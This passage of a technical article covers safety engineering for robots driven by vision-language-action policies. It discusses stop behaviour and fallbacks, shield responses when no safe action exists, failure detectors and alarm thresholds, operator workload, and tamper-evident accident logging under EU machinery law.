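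NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, a stricter level than SIL 2. That rating applies to the hardware. If a neural network on the main processors fails to detect a person, nothing triggers the island to stop the robot. Similarly, Mantis's certificate covers the arm's safety functions and would not make a VLA that controls the arm any more reliable.

### Where cutting power causes harm

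A robot holding up a load may drop it when the power goes off. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, warns that an arm can fall on a worker if a hydraulic line loses pressure. Electric arms usually have brakes that engage when the power fails, but the gripper may still let go, for instance if it uses an electromagnet. A 5-kilogram load that falls 1 metre delivers 49 joules, about 185 times the 0.265 joules that Römer and colleagues allow for contact with a free hand. In the annex relating ISO 10218-1 to European machinery law, ISO lists the position-holding clause among those that deal with a power failure.

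A spring that keeps the gripper closed without power would solve this problem, but if the gripper has closed on someone's fingers, cutting the power leaves them trapped. The arm's brakes can also trap someone, because they stop the arm's motion without removing its force. If the arm has compressed someone's hand by 1 centimetre and the contact has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre (an assumed value), the arm keeps pressing with 100 newtons after stopping. The person needs the gripper to open or the arm to back away. Both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on moving a robot without drive power, which rescuers may need to do.

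Hot liquids make an abrupt stop dangerous even if the power stays on. When a mug slows down at a rate $a$, the surface of the liquid tilts by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g}$$

and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a robot carries an 8-centimetre-wide mug of coffee at 0.5 metres per second. If it stops in 0.1 seconds, the surface tilts by 27 degrees and the coffee rises 2 centimetres at the edge. If it takes 0.5 seconds, the coffee rises only 0.4 centimetres. (Sloshing would raise both figures.) But the gentler stop takes 12.5 centimetres instead of 2.5, and the robot may not have the extra 10 centimetres if a person is in front of it.

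ISO 10218-2, the part of the robot safety standard that covers complete robot applications, excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acids.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall. A crude model of the fall is a rigid, uniform rod 1.7 metres tall that weighs 60 kilograms. If the rod starts to fall from a lean of 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. Its top lands at 7 metres per second, and the fall releases about 500 joules. A real humanoid would partly crumple, which changes these figures, but anyone closer to it than its own height is at risk.

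A humanoid that has stopped walking could still fall on someone 1 metre away, whereas a stationary arm on a fixed base poses little danger at that distance. Speed and separation monitoring treats a stopped robot as safe, so for a humanoid the required distance has to include the area in which it might land.

Existing standards do not cover this hazard in factories. In a proposal, BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, on service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. According to a copy of the proposal from the British trade association MTA, balancing robots were already in use.

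ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that falling after a loss of power was one of the new hazards the standard had to cover. Members approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028.

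By June 2026 the document was a committee draft, so its content can still change considerably. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, which means it will not apply to a humanoid in a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part is planned on integrating these robots into complete applications.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, including work on controllers that cope with falls and hardware faults. It found that the use of safety standards in research lags behind the technology.

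### An order of fallbacks

These cases suggest an order in which a robot could try its fallbacks, from the easiest to reverse to the most final:

1. Slow down while the planned path is still clear but the margin is shrinking or the sensor readings are getting old.
2. Hold position under power if the path is blocked. Nobody may be in contact with the arm, nothing may be approaching it, and the load must be secure.
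3. Retreat if something is approaching or the arm is pressing on a person. The way back must be clear.
4. Set the load down if the robot cannot hold it safely for long. There must be a stable surface within reach and nobody underneath.
5. Sit or kneel if a balancing robot is about to lose power. Its balance control must still work, and the floor around it must be clear.
6. Remove power once the robot is in a posture that it can keep without power, or immediately if its controller has failed.

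The robot should start with the first option on the list whose conditions hold. When a person presses the emergency button, it should make a category 0 or 1 stop without checking the list first.

The first five options all need a working controller, and most of them need working sensors. This is the functional-safety engineers' strongest argument, because a robot with a faulty controller may be unable to sit down and unable to detect that it can't. A timer on the separate stop path can limit the danger. For example, the robot could have 2 seconds to sit before the safety controller cuts the power, whether or not it has finished. This is a category 1 stop with a longer controlled phase, so it fits existing practice. However, a faulty robot would stay powered for up to 2 seconds, in which it could travel 1 metre at 0.5 metres per second.

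The choice of fallback should not depend on the VLA either. Engineers can approve a fallback for each phase of a task in advance, such as "set down" while the robot is carrying a tray and "open the gripper" while it is handing something to a person. Gill-Lakhowal recommends this for industrial robots and notes that PackML and ISA-88, two factory standards for describing the states of a machine or process, may already define suitable fallbacks. He also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault. If a supervisor cancels a task, the robot still works and can finish setting down the tray.

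Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. If stopping is dangerous during only 2 percent of a task, 50 random stops have a 36 percent chance of missing that phase entirely, and it takes about 150 stops to have a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. Engineers should therefore also stop the robot at the moments they consider most dangerous.

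### When a filter finds no safe action

A barrier filter's solver may return no solution. If the filter commands velocities and treats the obstacle as stationary during each step, as Agarwal's does, standing still is always a solution while $h$ is at least zero. So when the solver returns no solution, either it has failed or the filter's estimate already places part of the robot inside the margin.

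Suppose the gripper must stay 5 centimetres away from two glasses, but someone moves one, leaving the gripper between them and 4 centimetres from each. Both values of $h$ are now −1 centimetre. With a barrier gain $\alpha$ of 10, the gripper would have to move away from both glasses at 10 centimetres per second, which is impossible. The filter also rejects lifting the gripper straight up, which would get it out, because this does not immediately increase either distance. It rejects standing still too, although the gripper would then touch neither glass.

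Published systems respond to such situations in very different ways. KNOWS falls back on what its developers call an emergency stop, although in industrial terms an automatic stop is a protective stop. Agarwal's shield executes the policy's original action and records that it did so. Bolla's lookahead filter, which predicts outcomes with a simulator, tries to lift the gripper. The shield in *CarryOn* (2026) executes the actions in a chunk up to the first one it has to block, and if that is the very first action, it makes a short retreat. The table shows what these responses would probably do in the scene with the glasses and in one where a hand approaches the arm:

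| Response | Between two stationary glasses | Hand approaching from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Touches nothing but may stay stuck | The hand may still hit the arm |
| Policy's original action | May escape or hit a glass | May move towards the hand |
| Lift by 2 centimetres | Starts to escape if the space above is clear | Probably too small to avoid the hand |
| Short retreat | Escapes if the way back is clear | Helps unless the hand is behind the arm |

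Stopping is the most predictable response, but it can leave the robot stuck if the policy keeps proposing the same action. KNOWS also protects only the gripper, so stopping could leave the forearm in the path of a moving obstacle.

Executing the original action is the hardest choice to defend because it gives the policy full control just when the filter estimates that the robot is too close to the hazard. It keeps the robot working if the estimate is wrong, for instance when the tracker has placed the hazard on top of the arm, but the filter cannot distinguish this case from real danger. Agarwal acknowledges that the current version has no certified fallback.

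Bolla's results suggest that a simple escape motion can be valuable. With π0.5, the filter used lifting motions in only 1.4 to 1.8 percent of decisions, but they occurred in 74 percent of the episodes it made safe on LIBERO-Spatial and 42 percent of those on LIBERO-10. In most of these episodes, the filter also switched to another of the policy's action chunks. Lifting alone accounted for 5 of the 46 rescued episodes on LIBERO-Spatial and 2 of the 50 on LIBERO-10.

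The lookahead filter, however, uses a lift only if the simulator predicts fewer violations for the lift than for the best available chunk. Otherwise the robot executes that chunk, even though the filter has predicted that it is unsafe. The filter has no option to keep the robot still. The calculation can also take up to 12.4 seconds, during which the simulated world is paused. A real robot would need another fallback during that time, such as holding its position.

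Retreating is a sensible default for an arm because the space it just left was recently free. Someone may have moved into that space since, so the robot should check the way back before it moves. *CarryOn* predicts the gripper's actual motion from the controller's response and the movement already under way, so its shield can account for an arm that does not follow a command exactly.

The verified braking of PACS avoids some of these difficulties, but its checks would not reveal that stopping will spill the coffee.

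### Clearing a stop and starting again

In ordinary machine safety, clearing a stop only permits the machine to move, and a separate command starts it. This keeps a robot from moving the moment someone releases the stop button. ISO 10218-1 covers restart interlocks and resets in one clause and how to implement them in an annex. Under NFPA 79, a US standard for industrial machinery, a category 0 stop also requires a reset to the initial state, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

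Who may clear the stop should depend on why it happened. A reasonable division for a VLA robot would be:

| Reason for the stop | Who clears it | What they check first |
|---|---|---|
| A person came close and left | The safety controller | The sensors cover the whole area, and it is empty |
| The filter found no safe action | An operator | New measurements show a clear path |
| The robot hit or gripped a person | A trained person at the robot | The person is free and has received help, and the arm is undamaged |
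| Someone pressed the emergency button | A trained person at the robot | The cause is known and gone, and the area is empty |
| The stop circuit has a fault | A technician | The repair is complete, and a test stop works |

A remote operator could take over in the second case if the cameras show enough of the scene. The other cases need either a safety-rated sensor or someone who can look behind the robot.

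A closed gate does not prove that the area is empty. Hackaday describes a 1984 accident in the United States in which a worker crossed the safety rail around a robot to clean up scrap metal, bypassing the gate that would have stopped the robot. The robot's back end crushed him in a spot he had apparently considered safe. The same could happen after a stop if whoever restarts the robot checks only the gate.

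When a VLA robot resumes after a halt, it should discard the rest of its old action chunk and compute a new one from current images, because the scene may have changed. Filters that measure an obstacle's shape only at the start of an episode must measure it again, since a person who freed the arm may also have moved the objects around it. *CarryOn* updates its motion history only with actions the robot executed, so that withheld actions don't distort later predictions.

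Someone may also have pushed the arm into a position that never occurs in the demonstrations. A conventional controller should then move it slowly back to a demonstrated position, with the separate stop active, before the policy takes over. If the robot soon stops again for the same reason, another restart is unlikely to help, and a person has to change the scene or the task.

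## When to call a human and how many calls people can handle

A robot that keeps stopping for the same reason needs help, but many failures cause no stop. For example, a gripper might close just beside a sponge, and the arm might then move to the basket and open its empty fingers. The shield would allow every action because no motion came near anything fragile, but the sponge would still be on the table. Other times, the robot stops but doesn't need help. If a person's hand crosses the arm's path during a task that is going well, the shield brakes and the robot then continues on its own.

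Unsafe actions and failing tasks need separate detectors. A shield checks one action at a time, while a failure detector monitors the whole episode and estimates whether the policy is failing or about to fail, often from evidence that builds up over several seconds. Its alarm can trigger an automatic retry or a call to a person.

How quickly an alarm is needed depends on the failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) separates erratic behaviour from a lack of progress. An erratic policy switches between plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and can knock things over. Other policies fail without erratic movement, by stalling or confidently putting an object in the wrong place, and the alarm for those failures can usually wait a few seconds.

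### Failure signals inside the policy

A VLA's internal activations tend to differ between successful and failing runs. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small classifier that turns last-layer activations into a failure score in under a millisecond. It learns from runs that people label only as successes or failures, without marking when a run went wrong.

To test transfer, the developers left some tasks out of training, including 3 of the 10 in LIBERO-10. One version of the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.78 on the unseen ones across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark. The best competing method scored 0.74 on the unseen tasks.

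*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested SAFE on a physical arm running π0.5. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On a group of tasks called Cube, SAFE scored 0.99 on familiar tasks and 0.80 on unseen ones. On kitchen tasks, it scored 0.78 on familiar tasks and 0.88 on unseen ones, so a good score on one set of tasks does not predict the score on another.

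Park and colleagues blame part of the problem on the labels. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. They train their own detector only to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one. A second training rule keeps the score higher after its sharpest rise than before it. The detector achieved 0.91 on the unseen Cube tasks and 0.97 on the unseen kitchen tasks. All these figures average over settings that permit false alarms in 15 to 25 percent of successful runs, which is a lot if a person has to answer each one.

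Progress probes need no failed runs at all. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a linear function that estimates from π0.5's activations how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The alarm score is the robot's lag behind schedule,

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\hat\zeta_t$ is the estimate at time $t$ and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half of the task should remain after 10. If the probe estimates that 80 percent remains, the lag is 0.3. The score also rises with every second in which the estimate doesn't change, so the monitor works partly as a clock and can flag a slow robot that would have finished.

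In simulation, the probe's AUROC for whole episodes was 0.91, and 0.90 on unseen tasks. SAFE scored 0.93 and 0.90 on the same runs but was trained on an additional 300 failed runs. But the probe's warnings come late. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19 percent by halfway and 64 percent by the end.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the probe on a physical arm, running each of six tasks 20 times. Its AUROC for individual moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The six scores average 0.72, although the paper gives 0.78. Oddly, the coffee-bean score was higher, at 0.84, when the probe was trained only on other tasks, which suggests that tests of this size are very noisy.

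### Signals in the actions and images

Agia's method checks whether a policy's successive plans are consistent. When a robot executes only the first half of each action chunk, the second half covers the same moments as the start of the next chunk, and a consistent policy plans similar motion both times. Two single chunks can differ by chance, so the monitor samples many chunks at each call, measures how much the sets from consecutive calls differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. In parallel, a vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and checks whether the robot is making progress.

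In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, the consistency check caught 99 percent of failures and raised no alarm on 94 percent of successes. In tests designed to produce failures without erratic behavior, it caught only 44 percent, but adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent. On a real chair-pushing task with ten successful and ten failed runs, the combined monitor caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm. It needed no failed runs for training and only ten successful ones to set the threshold. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer a query, which is tolerable when a robot has stalled but too slow when it is behaving erratically.

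Agia used diffusion policies trained for a single task. SAFE applied the consistency check to VLAs, with ten samples per call, and found it less dependable. On unseen tasks, the check's AUROC was 0.85 with π0-FAST but 0.48 with π0, no better than guessing. Generating ten samples instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

A detector could raise an alarm sooner if it also predicted the effect of the next action chunk. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train one network on successful and failed runs to score the current camera images. A second network predicts how the first network's representation of the scene will change if the robot executes the proposed chunk, and the system scores that prediction too. This adds 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call.

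Across four simulated settings, the combined monitor had an average balanced accuracy of 0.80 and raised its first alarm 41 percent of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100 percent. On a physical arm, its accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. Feeding the predictor actions from a different run lowered its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67, so its forecast does depend on the action. (That is easier than picking the safest of several similar actions, which defeated Bolla's critics.)

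Early alarms help little if they are inaccurate. One competing method that Liu and colleagues tested gave its first alarm 16 percent of the way through a failed run, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Learns from | Accuracy | Unseen tasks | Average first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successes and failures | AUROC 0.81 | AUROC 0.78 | 75% of the episode, in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test |
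| Agia's combined monitor | 10 to 50 successes, for the threshold | 19 of 20 real runs | Needs new calibration runs | 9.6 seconds |
| Progress probes | Successes | AUROC 0.91 | AUROC 0.90 | 60% of the episode |
| ReAP | Successes and failures | Balanced accuracy 0.80 | No separate test in the main experiments | 41% of the episode |

The rows come from different policies and tasks, so they do not rank the detectors.

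### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these detectors outputs a score, and the robot raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from successful runs that the detector did not train on.

Suppose engineers record 19 such runs and note the highest failure score in each. They sort the 19 values and use the 18th as the threshold. If the next successful run resembles these, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places in the order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent. In general, with $n$ runs and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the value at position

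$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

A permitted rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 runs. With only ten, as in Agia's chair test, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 11, even with the threshold set at the highest recorded score. SAFE varies the threshold over the course of the run, since a score that is normal near the end may be alarming at the start.

The guarantee holds however the detector works, but only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Engineers who calibrate in a bright laboratory cannot count on the 10 percent figure in a dim kitchen. SAFE calibrates on familiar tasks and then tests on unseen ones, which breaks this assumption. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that always gives the same score would satisfy it while missing every failure.

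### Asking before the robot moves

A robot should sometimes ask for help before anything has gone wrong. For example, it may be told to put the bowl in the microwave and find both a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule for such cases called KnowNo. A language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

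Conformal calibration sets this threshold too, using instructions for which people have marked the right option. The threshold is low enough to keep the right option in, say, 90 percent of cases. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both options remain and the robot asks a person. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl, the probabilities might change to 0.85 and 0.05, so only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts alone. As long as the person answers correctly and new instructions resemble the calibration set, the robot chooses the right option at least 90 percent of the time.

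A VLA outputs continuous motion without a list of options, so the rule suits a planner that gives the VLA its instructions. The rule also cannot help if the robot chooses the right bowl and then drops it.

### How many operators the alarms require

Suppose a failure detector checks a robot every 0.25 seconds and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of checks. At 14,400 checks an hour, each robot makes 14.4 false calls to a human, and twenty robots make 288. If each call takes two minutes, the false alarms alone create 576 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy 9.6 operators full time, or nearly one for every two robots.

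This calculation assumes that a robot keeps producing new alarms while someone handles the previous one. If it pauses during the call instead, it makes 9.7 calls per hour, and the fleet needs 6.5 operators. But each robot then stands still for a third of the time, even if someone always answers immediately.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check is realistic for current detectors. A one-minute task contains 240 checks, so if errors are independent, 21 percent of successful one-minute tasks will have at least one false alarm. That is within the range of 15 to 25 percent that Park and colleagues used. If each robot attempts 60 tasks an hour and fails at 5 percent of them, real failures add another 60 calls an hour across the fleet, which takes two more operators.

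There are several ways to reduce the load:

| Change | False calls per hour, 20 robots | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 288 | 9.6 |
| A tenth as many false alarms per check | 29 | 1.0 |
| Operators handle calls in batches of three | 288 | 4.8 |
| The robot calls after three alarms in a row | 37 | 1.2 |
| A retry clears 80 percent of alarms | 58 | 1.9 |

The batching row assumes that the operator spends 90 of the 120 seconds understanding the scene and that three similar calls can share this time. Batching makes the first robot wait for the other two, so it only suits robots that can wait safely.

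Waiting for several alarms in a row before calling a human reduces false calls, but by much less than it would if each check made independent errors. Three false alarms in a row would then occur only about once in 70,000 robot-hours. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, however, so the detector tends to repeat its mistakes. The table is based on an assumed 80 percent chance that a false alarm repeats at the next check, which means the 14.4 alarms per robot come in about three bursts an hour. Treating each burst as one call reduces the fleet's total to 58, and ignoring bursts shorter than three checks reduces it to 37. Waiting for the third check delays a call by half a second, which matters little for a dropped sponge.

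A fleet also needs more operators than the average load alone would require, because calls arrive at random. Under standard queueing assumptions, if calls last two minutes on average, a robot waits an average of two minutes for a single operator who is busy half the time, and eight minutes for one who is busy 80 percent of the time.

### Retrying before calling

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested how much a robot can fix by itself. Backtrack adds a small failure detector, trained on thousands of the VLA's own runs, to an unchanged VLA. When the predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold, a controller moves the arm back along its recent path, typically for 50 steps or more, and the VLA tries again. The controller reverses the arm's actual motion because a blocked arm may not have moved as commanded.

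On LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of tasks with several stages, success rose with all three policies:

| Policy | Success alone | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Runs in both columns could take up to twice the usual number of steps, so extra time does not explain the gain. Landeg and Tambe used some of these runs to choose the settings. On the rest, π0.5 gained only 0.7 percentage points, while the other two policies kept their gains.

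Retrying before calling a person can reduce the number of calls. With π0-FAST, the detector fired in 33.7 percent of episodes, so sending every first alarm to a person would produce about 34 calls per 100 episodes. If the robot retried first and called only about tasks that remained unfinished, there would be about 8. With SmolVLA, the number would fall only from 43 to 32. The robot would need a reliable way to detect that a task is still unfinished.

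Many alarms occur in runs that would have succeeded anyway. In a separate test of the π0.5 detector, 135 of 2,772 runs failed. At the threshold Backtrack uses, the reported rates imply alarms in about 108 failed runs and 53 successful ones. A lower threshold would catch about 130 failures but interrupt about 161 successful runs, so more than half of the calls would be unnecessary.

Needless retries can cost successes too. If a retry rescues a share $c$ of failures and spoils a share $b$ of successes, it helps only when

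$$cF > bS$$

where $F$ and $S$ are the shares of runs that would have failed and succeeded. On one group of tasks π0.5 succeeded 99.2 percent of the time, so spoiling 1 percent of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. On LIBERO-Long, a version with a lower threshold and longer retreats lowered π0.5's success from 94.7 to 92.8 percent.

Backtrack has run only in simulation. It moves the arm back but leaves a fallen bottle where it is, and the reversed motion can push objects further.

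### Who answers the call

Companies already use remote helpers, who have very different amounts of control over the robots. At Plus One Robotics, which automates parcel handling, employees called crew chiefs help when the vision software cannot determine how to pick up a parcel. A crew chief looks at the image and indicates what to grip, and the robot computes the motion. The company has claimed that one person can serve up to 50 robots. That is plausible only if calls are short. A person who is busy 80 percent of the time can handle 288 ten-second calls per hour, or nearly six per robot. With two-minute calls, each robot could get help only about once every two hours.

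1X offers much more direct control of its home humanoid NEO. When it opened orders in October 2025, the company said owners could schedule an employee to steer the robot through chores it had not learned. The owner has to approve the session and can put areas of the home off limits. Because these sessions are scheduled, they can't help when an alarm goes off while the robot is holding a hot pan.

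Even an operator on duty cannot take over at once. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control in non-urgent situations. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. A robot arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 46 centimetres in 4.6 seconds. A remote operator also needs time to work out which robot is calling and what it was doing.

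The robot must therefore reach a safe waiting state, in a posture that suits its body and load, before it calls. A picking robot might put a difficult parcel aside and continue with the next one, so that a slow answer causes little delay. With a humanoid, the operator may need a warning before anything fails. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor that alerts operators when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely.

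The connection can also fail while someone is steering. A robot that keeps executing the last command will move with nobody in control, so the operator's station should send a regular signal and the robot should switch to a local fallback when the signal stops. If it waits half a second, a gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels another 10 centimetres. The shield should stay active during remote control too, because an operator with a delayed, narrow camera view can miss a hand beside the arm.

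The number of robots one person can supervise depends on more than the time spent handling calls. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) modelled how many drones one operator could control. Their estimates fell by up to 67 percent once they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Most of this waiting occurred because operators had lost track of the situation and did not notice that a drone needed them. Robot arms differ from drones, but an operator who switches between 20 kitchens faces the same difficulty.

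### Automatic recovery or a human decision

Supporters of automatic recovery can point out that a retry starts immediately and takes no operator time. Many alarms are false, and a person who keeps answering them will probably start to approve the robot's next step without looking closely. A simple retreat also leaves operators free for cases where they can help.

Supporters of letting a human decide can reply that a retry may repeat the mistake. If the policy misunderstood the instruction, it will probably reach for the wrong bowl again. A retry can also turn a small failure into a larger one, for example when the arm moves back through broken glass or lifts a torn bag again. A failure detector's score gives the chance that the task will fail but doesn't measure how much harm another attempt could do.

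The consequences of a failed retry are therefore a better guide than the score alone. A robot that missed a sponge can try again two or three times, but one that has spilled liquid near a power socket, dropped a knife or touched a person should wait for someone to look. Engineers can assign these responses to each task in advance, as they do with fallbacks, and limit the number of retries. In Landeg and Tambe's tests with π0.5, allowing up to five retreats instead of one made no measurable difference, so the limit can be low. When the robot calls, the operator should receive the last few seconds of video, the instruction and the reason for the alarm, which shortens the call and makes a careless answer less likely.

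## What to log and who may read it

The video and alarm data that a robot sends to an operator can also help explain an accident. If someone finds a broken glass beside the robot and a colleague with a cut hand, an investigator needs to know what the policy proposed, what the shield did and why, what the sensors measured, how the arm moved, and whom the robot alerted. If the robot recorded none of this, the investigator depends on the manufacturer's goodwill, as Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robot Accident Investigation*, and the manufacturer may not have the answers either.

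### A minimal record

The two invented entries below use the earlier example of a gripper that must stay 5 centimetres from a glass. In the first, the shield shortens a movement. In the second, the forearm blocks the camera's view and the robot halts.

| Field | Clipped action | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder clock | 14:03:22.150 | 14:07:51.400 |
| Robot clock | 14:03:22.148 | 14:07:51.397 |
| Versions | Policy 4.2, shield 1.9, settings 31 | Policy 4.2, shield 1.9, settings 31 |
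| Instruction | Put the sponge in the basket | Put the sponge in the basket |
| Sensors | Glass 6.0 cm from gripper, image 60 ms old | No view of the glass for 400 ms |
| Nominal action | 2.0 cm towards the glass | 1.5 cm towards the basket |
| Shield's decision | Clip | Reject |
| Reason | Move would leave 4.0 cm, minimum is 5.0 | Glass position too old, limit is 250 ms |
| Command sent | 1.0 cm towards the glass | Hold position under power |
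| Measured motion | 1.1 cm | 0.8 cm, then still after 90 ms |
| Alert | None | Operator 7, who answered after 41 s |

In the first entry, the shield calculated correctly, but the arm moved a millimetre too far and ended up inside the margin. This error would not show in a log that recorded only the command. Without the nominal action, an investigator could not tell whether the move towards the glass came from the policy or the shield.

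The shield should log the reason for each decision as it makes it, using the numbers it compared. For a learned judge, these are the danger score and the threshold, which show why the shield acted but not why the score was high. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) similarly argues for recording the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the component that applies its ethical rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers of AI agents log rejected plans.

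An engineer may want to rerun the policy on the recorded images. For a policy such as π0.5, which generates actions from random noise, the log must include either the starting noise or the complete chunk of actions.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into a draft open standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The format has separate fields for an actuator's intended and actual positions, and another for the robot's decision and the reason for it.

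The draft would need additions for a shielded VLA. The actuator fields hold the command after the shield has changed it, so the nominal action would have to go in a field that manufacturers can define themselves. Every field for operational data is also optional, except the time and a checksum, so a recorder could meet the draft standard without logging the decision that caused an accident.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) tested such a recorder in a staged accident. A volunteer played a warehouse worker whose powered exoskeleton failed while he was lifting a box. The recorder sent 12 values per second to a laptop, and all of them dropped to zero when the power went off. Investigators who did not know the script identified the power loss with high confidence.

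They were less sure about an earlier scuffle in which the worker might have pushed a colleague. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms, but a fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle sensor data. A robot should therefore test its recorder before it starts work and flag any missing data. Logging once per second would also be too slow for a shield that runs at 20 hertz, because it would omit 19 of every 20 decisions.

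Winfield and colleagues explain their method with a fictional case that shows why the last field in the table, the alert, matters. An elderly woman falls at home, and her assistance robot fails to call for help. The log has no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's sensors. The robot had asked the woman aloud for help with the connection, but she probably did not understand the problem. The investigators recommend that the robot alert a maintenance engineer instead.

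### How much to keep and how to protect it

A robot can log numbers continuously, but it may not have enough storage to do the same with video. If each entry takes 1 kilobyte, 20 entries per second add up to 1.7 gigabytes a day. Two cameras that each save fifteen 100-kilobyte images per second produce 259 gigabytes a day. A rolling buffer uses less space by replacing the oldest images with new ones until a trigger saves the buffer's contents. A one-minute buffer for both cameras takes 180 megabytes.

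The triggers should include shield interventions, stops, high contact forces and operator takeovers. VDE, a German technical association, summarises an AI logging standard that covers routine operation and automated checks as well as human interventions. Logging routine operation matters because a shield that fails to detect a glass triggers nothing. Saving some clips at random gives engineers a chance to find these failures.

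The right buffer length depends on how soon people notice harm. According to Winfield and colleagues, flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough for a crash, but a robot may need a longer buffer because someone may find a cracked dish an hour after the robot put it away.

Clocks need to agree closely because an error of just 0.1 seconds can make a late stop look timely. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 16 centimetres in that time. Under the draft standard, the log includes both the robot's time and the recorder's, so an investigator can correct a constant offset between them.

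The recorder also needs storage that keeps data without power, and its own small power reserve so that it can finish writing after a power cut. It should write each intervention to that storage immediately, because entries still in working memory would be lost.

Protection against tampering takes more than a checksum. The draft standard uses a non-cryptographic one, which can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who alters an entry can compute a new checksum. A stronger method links the entries:

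$$c_i = \text{Hash}(c_{i-1},\, r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the new entry and $c_{i-1}$ is the code of the previous one. Changing an old entry changes every later code. The log's owner could still recompute the whole chain, so the robot should regularly send its latest code to an outside party.

Software agents have the same problem. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use simple log files that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends append-only storage. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that signs each agent run and lets an auditor replay it. Replaying a robot's software can reproduce its decisions but not physical events, such as a glass sliding across a table.

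### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Annex III contains these logging duties:

- The machine must collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration.
- It must keep a log of data "generated in relation to an intervention" and of the safety software versions uploaded after it went on the market or into service. The period is five years after the upload.
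- If it has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, it must record data on how its software-based safety systems make decisions. The period is one year after collection.

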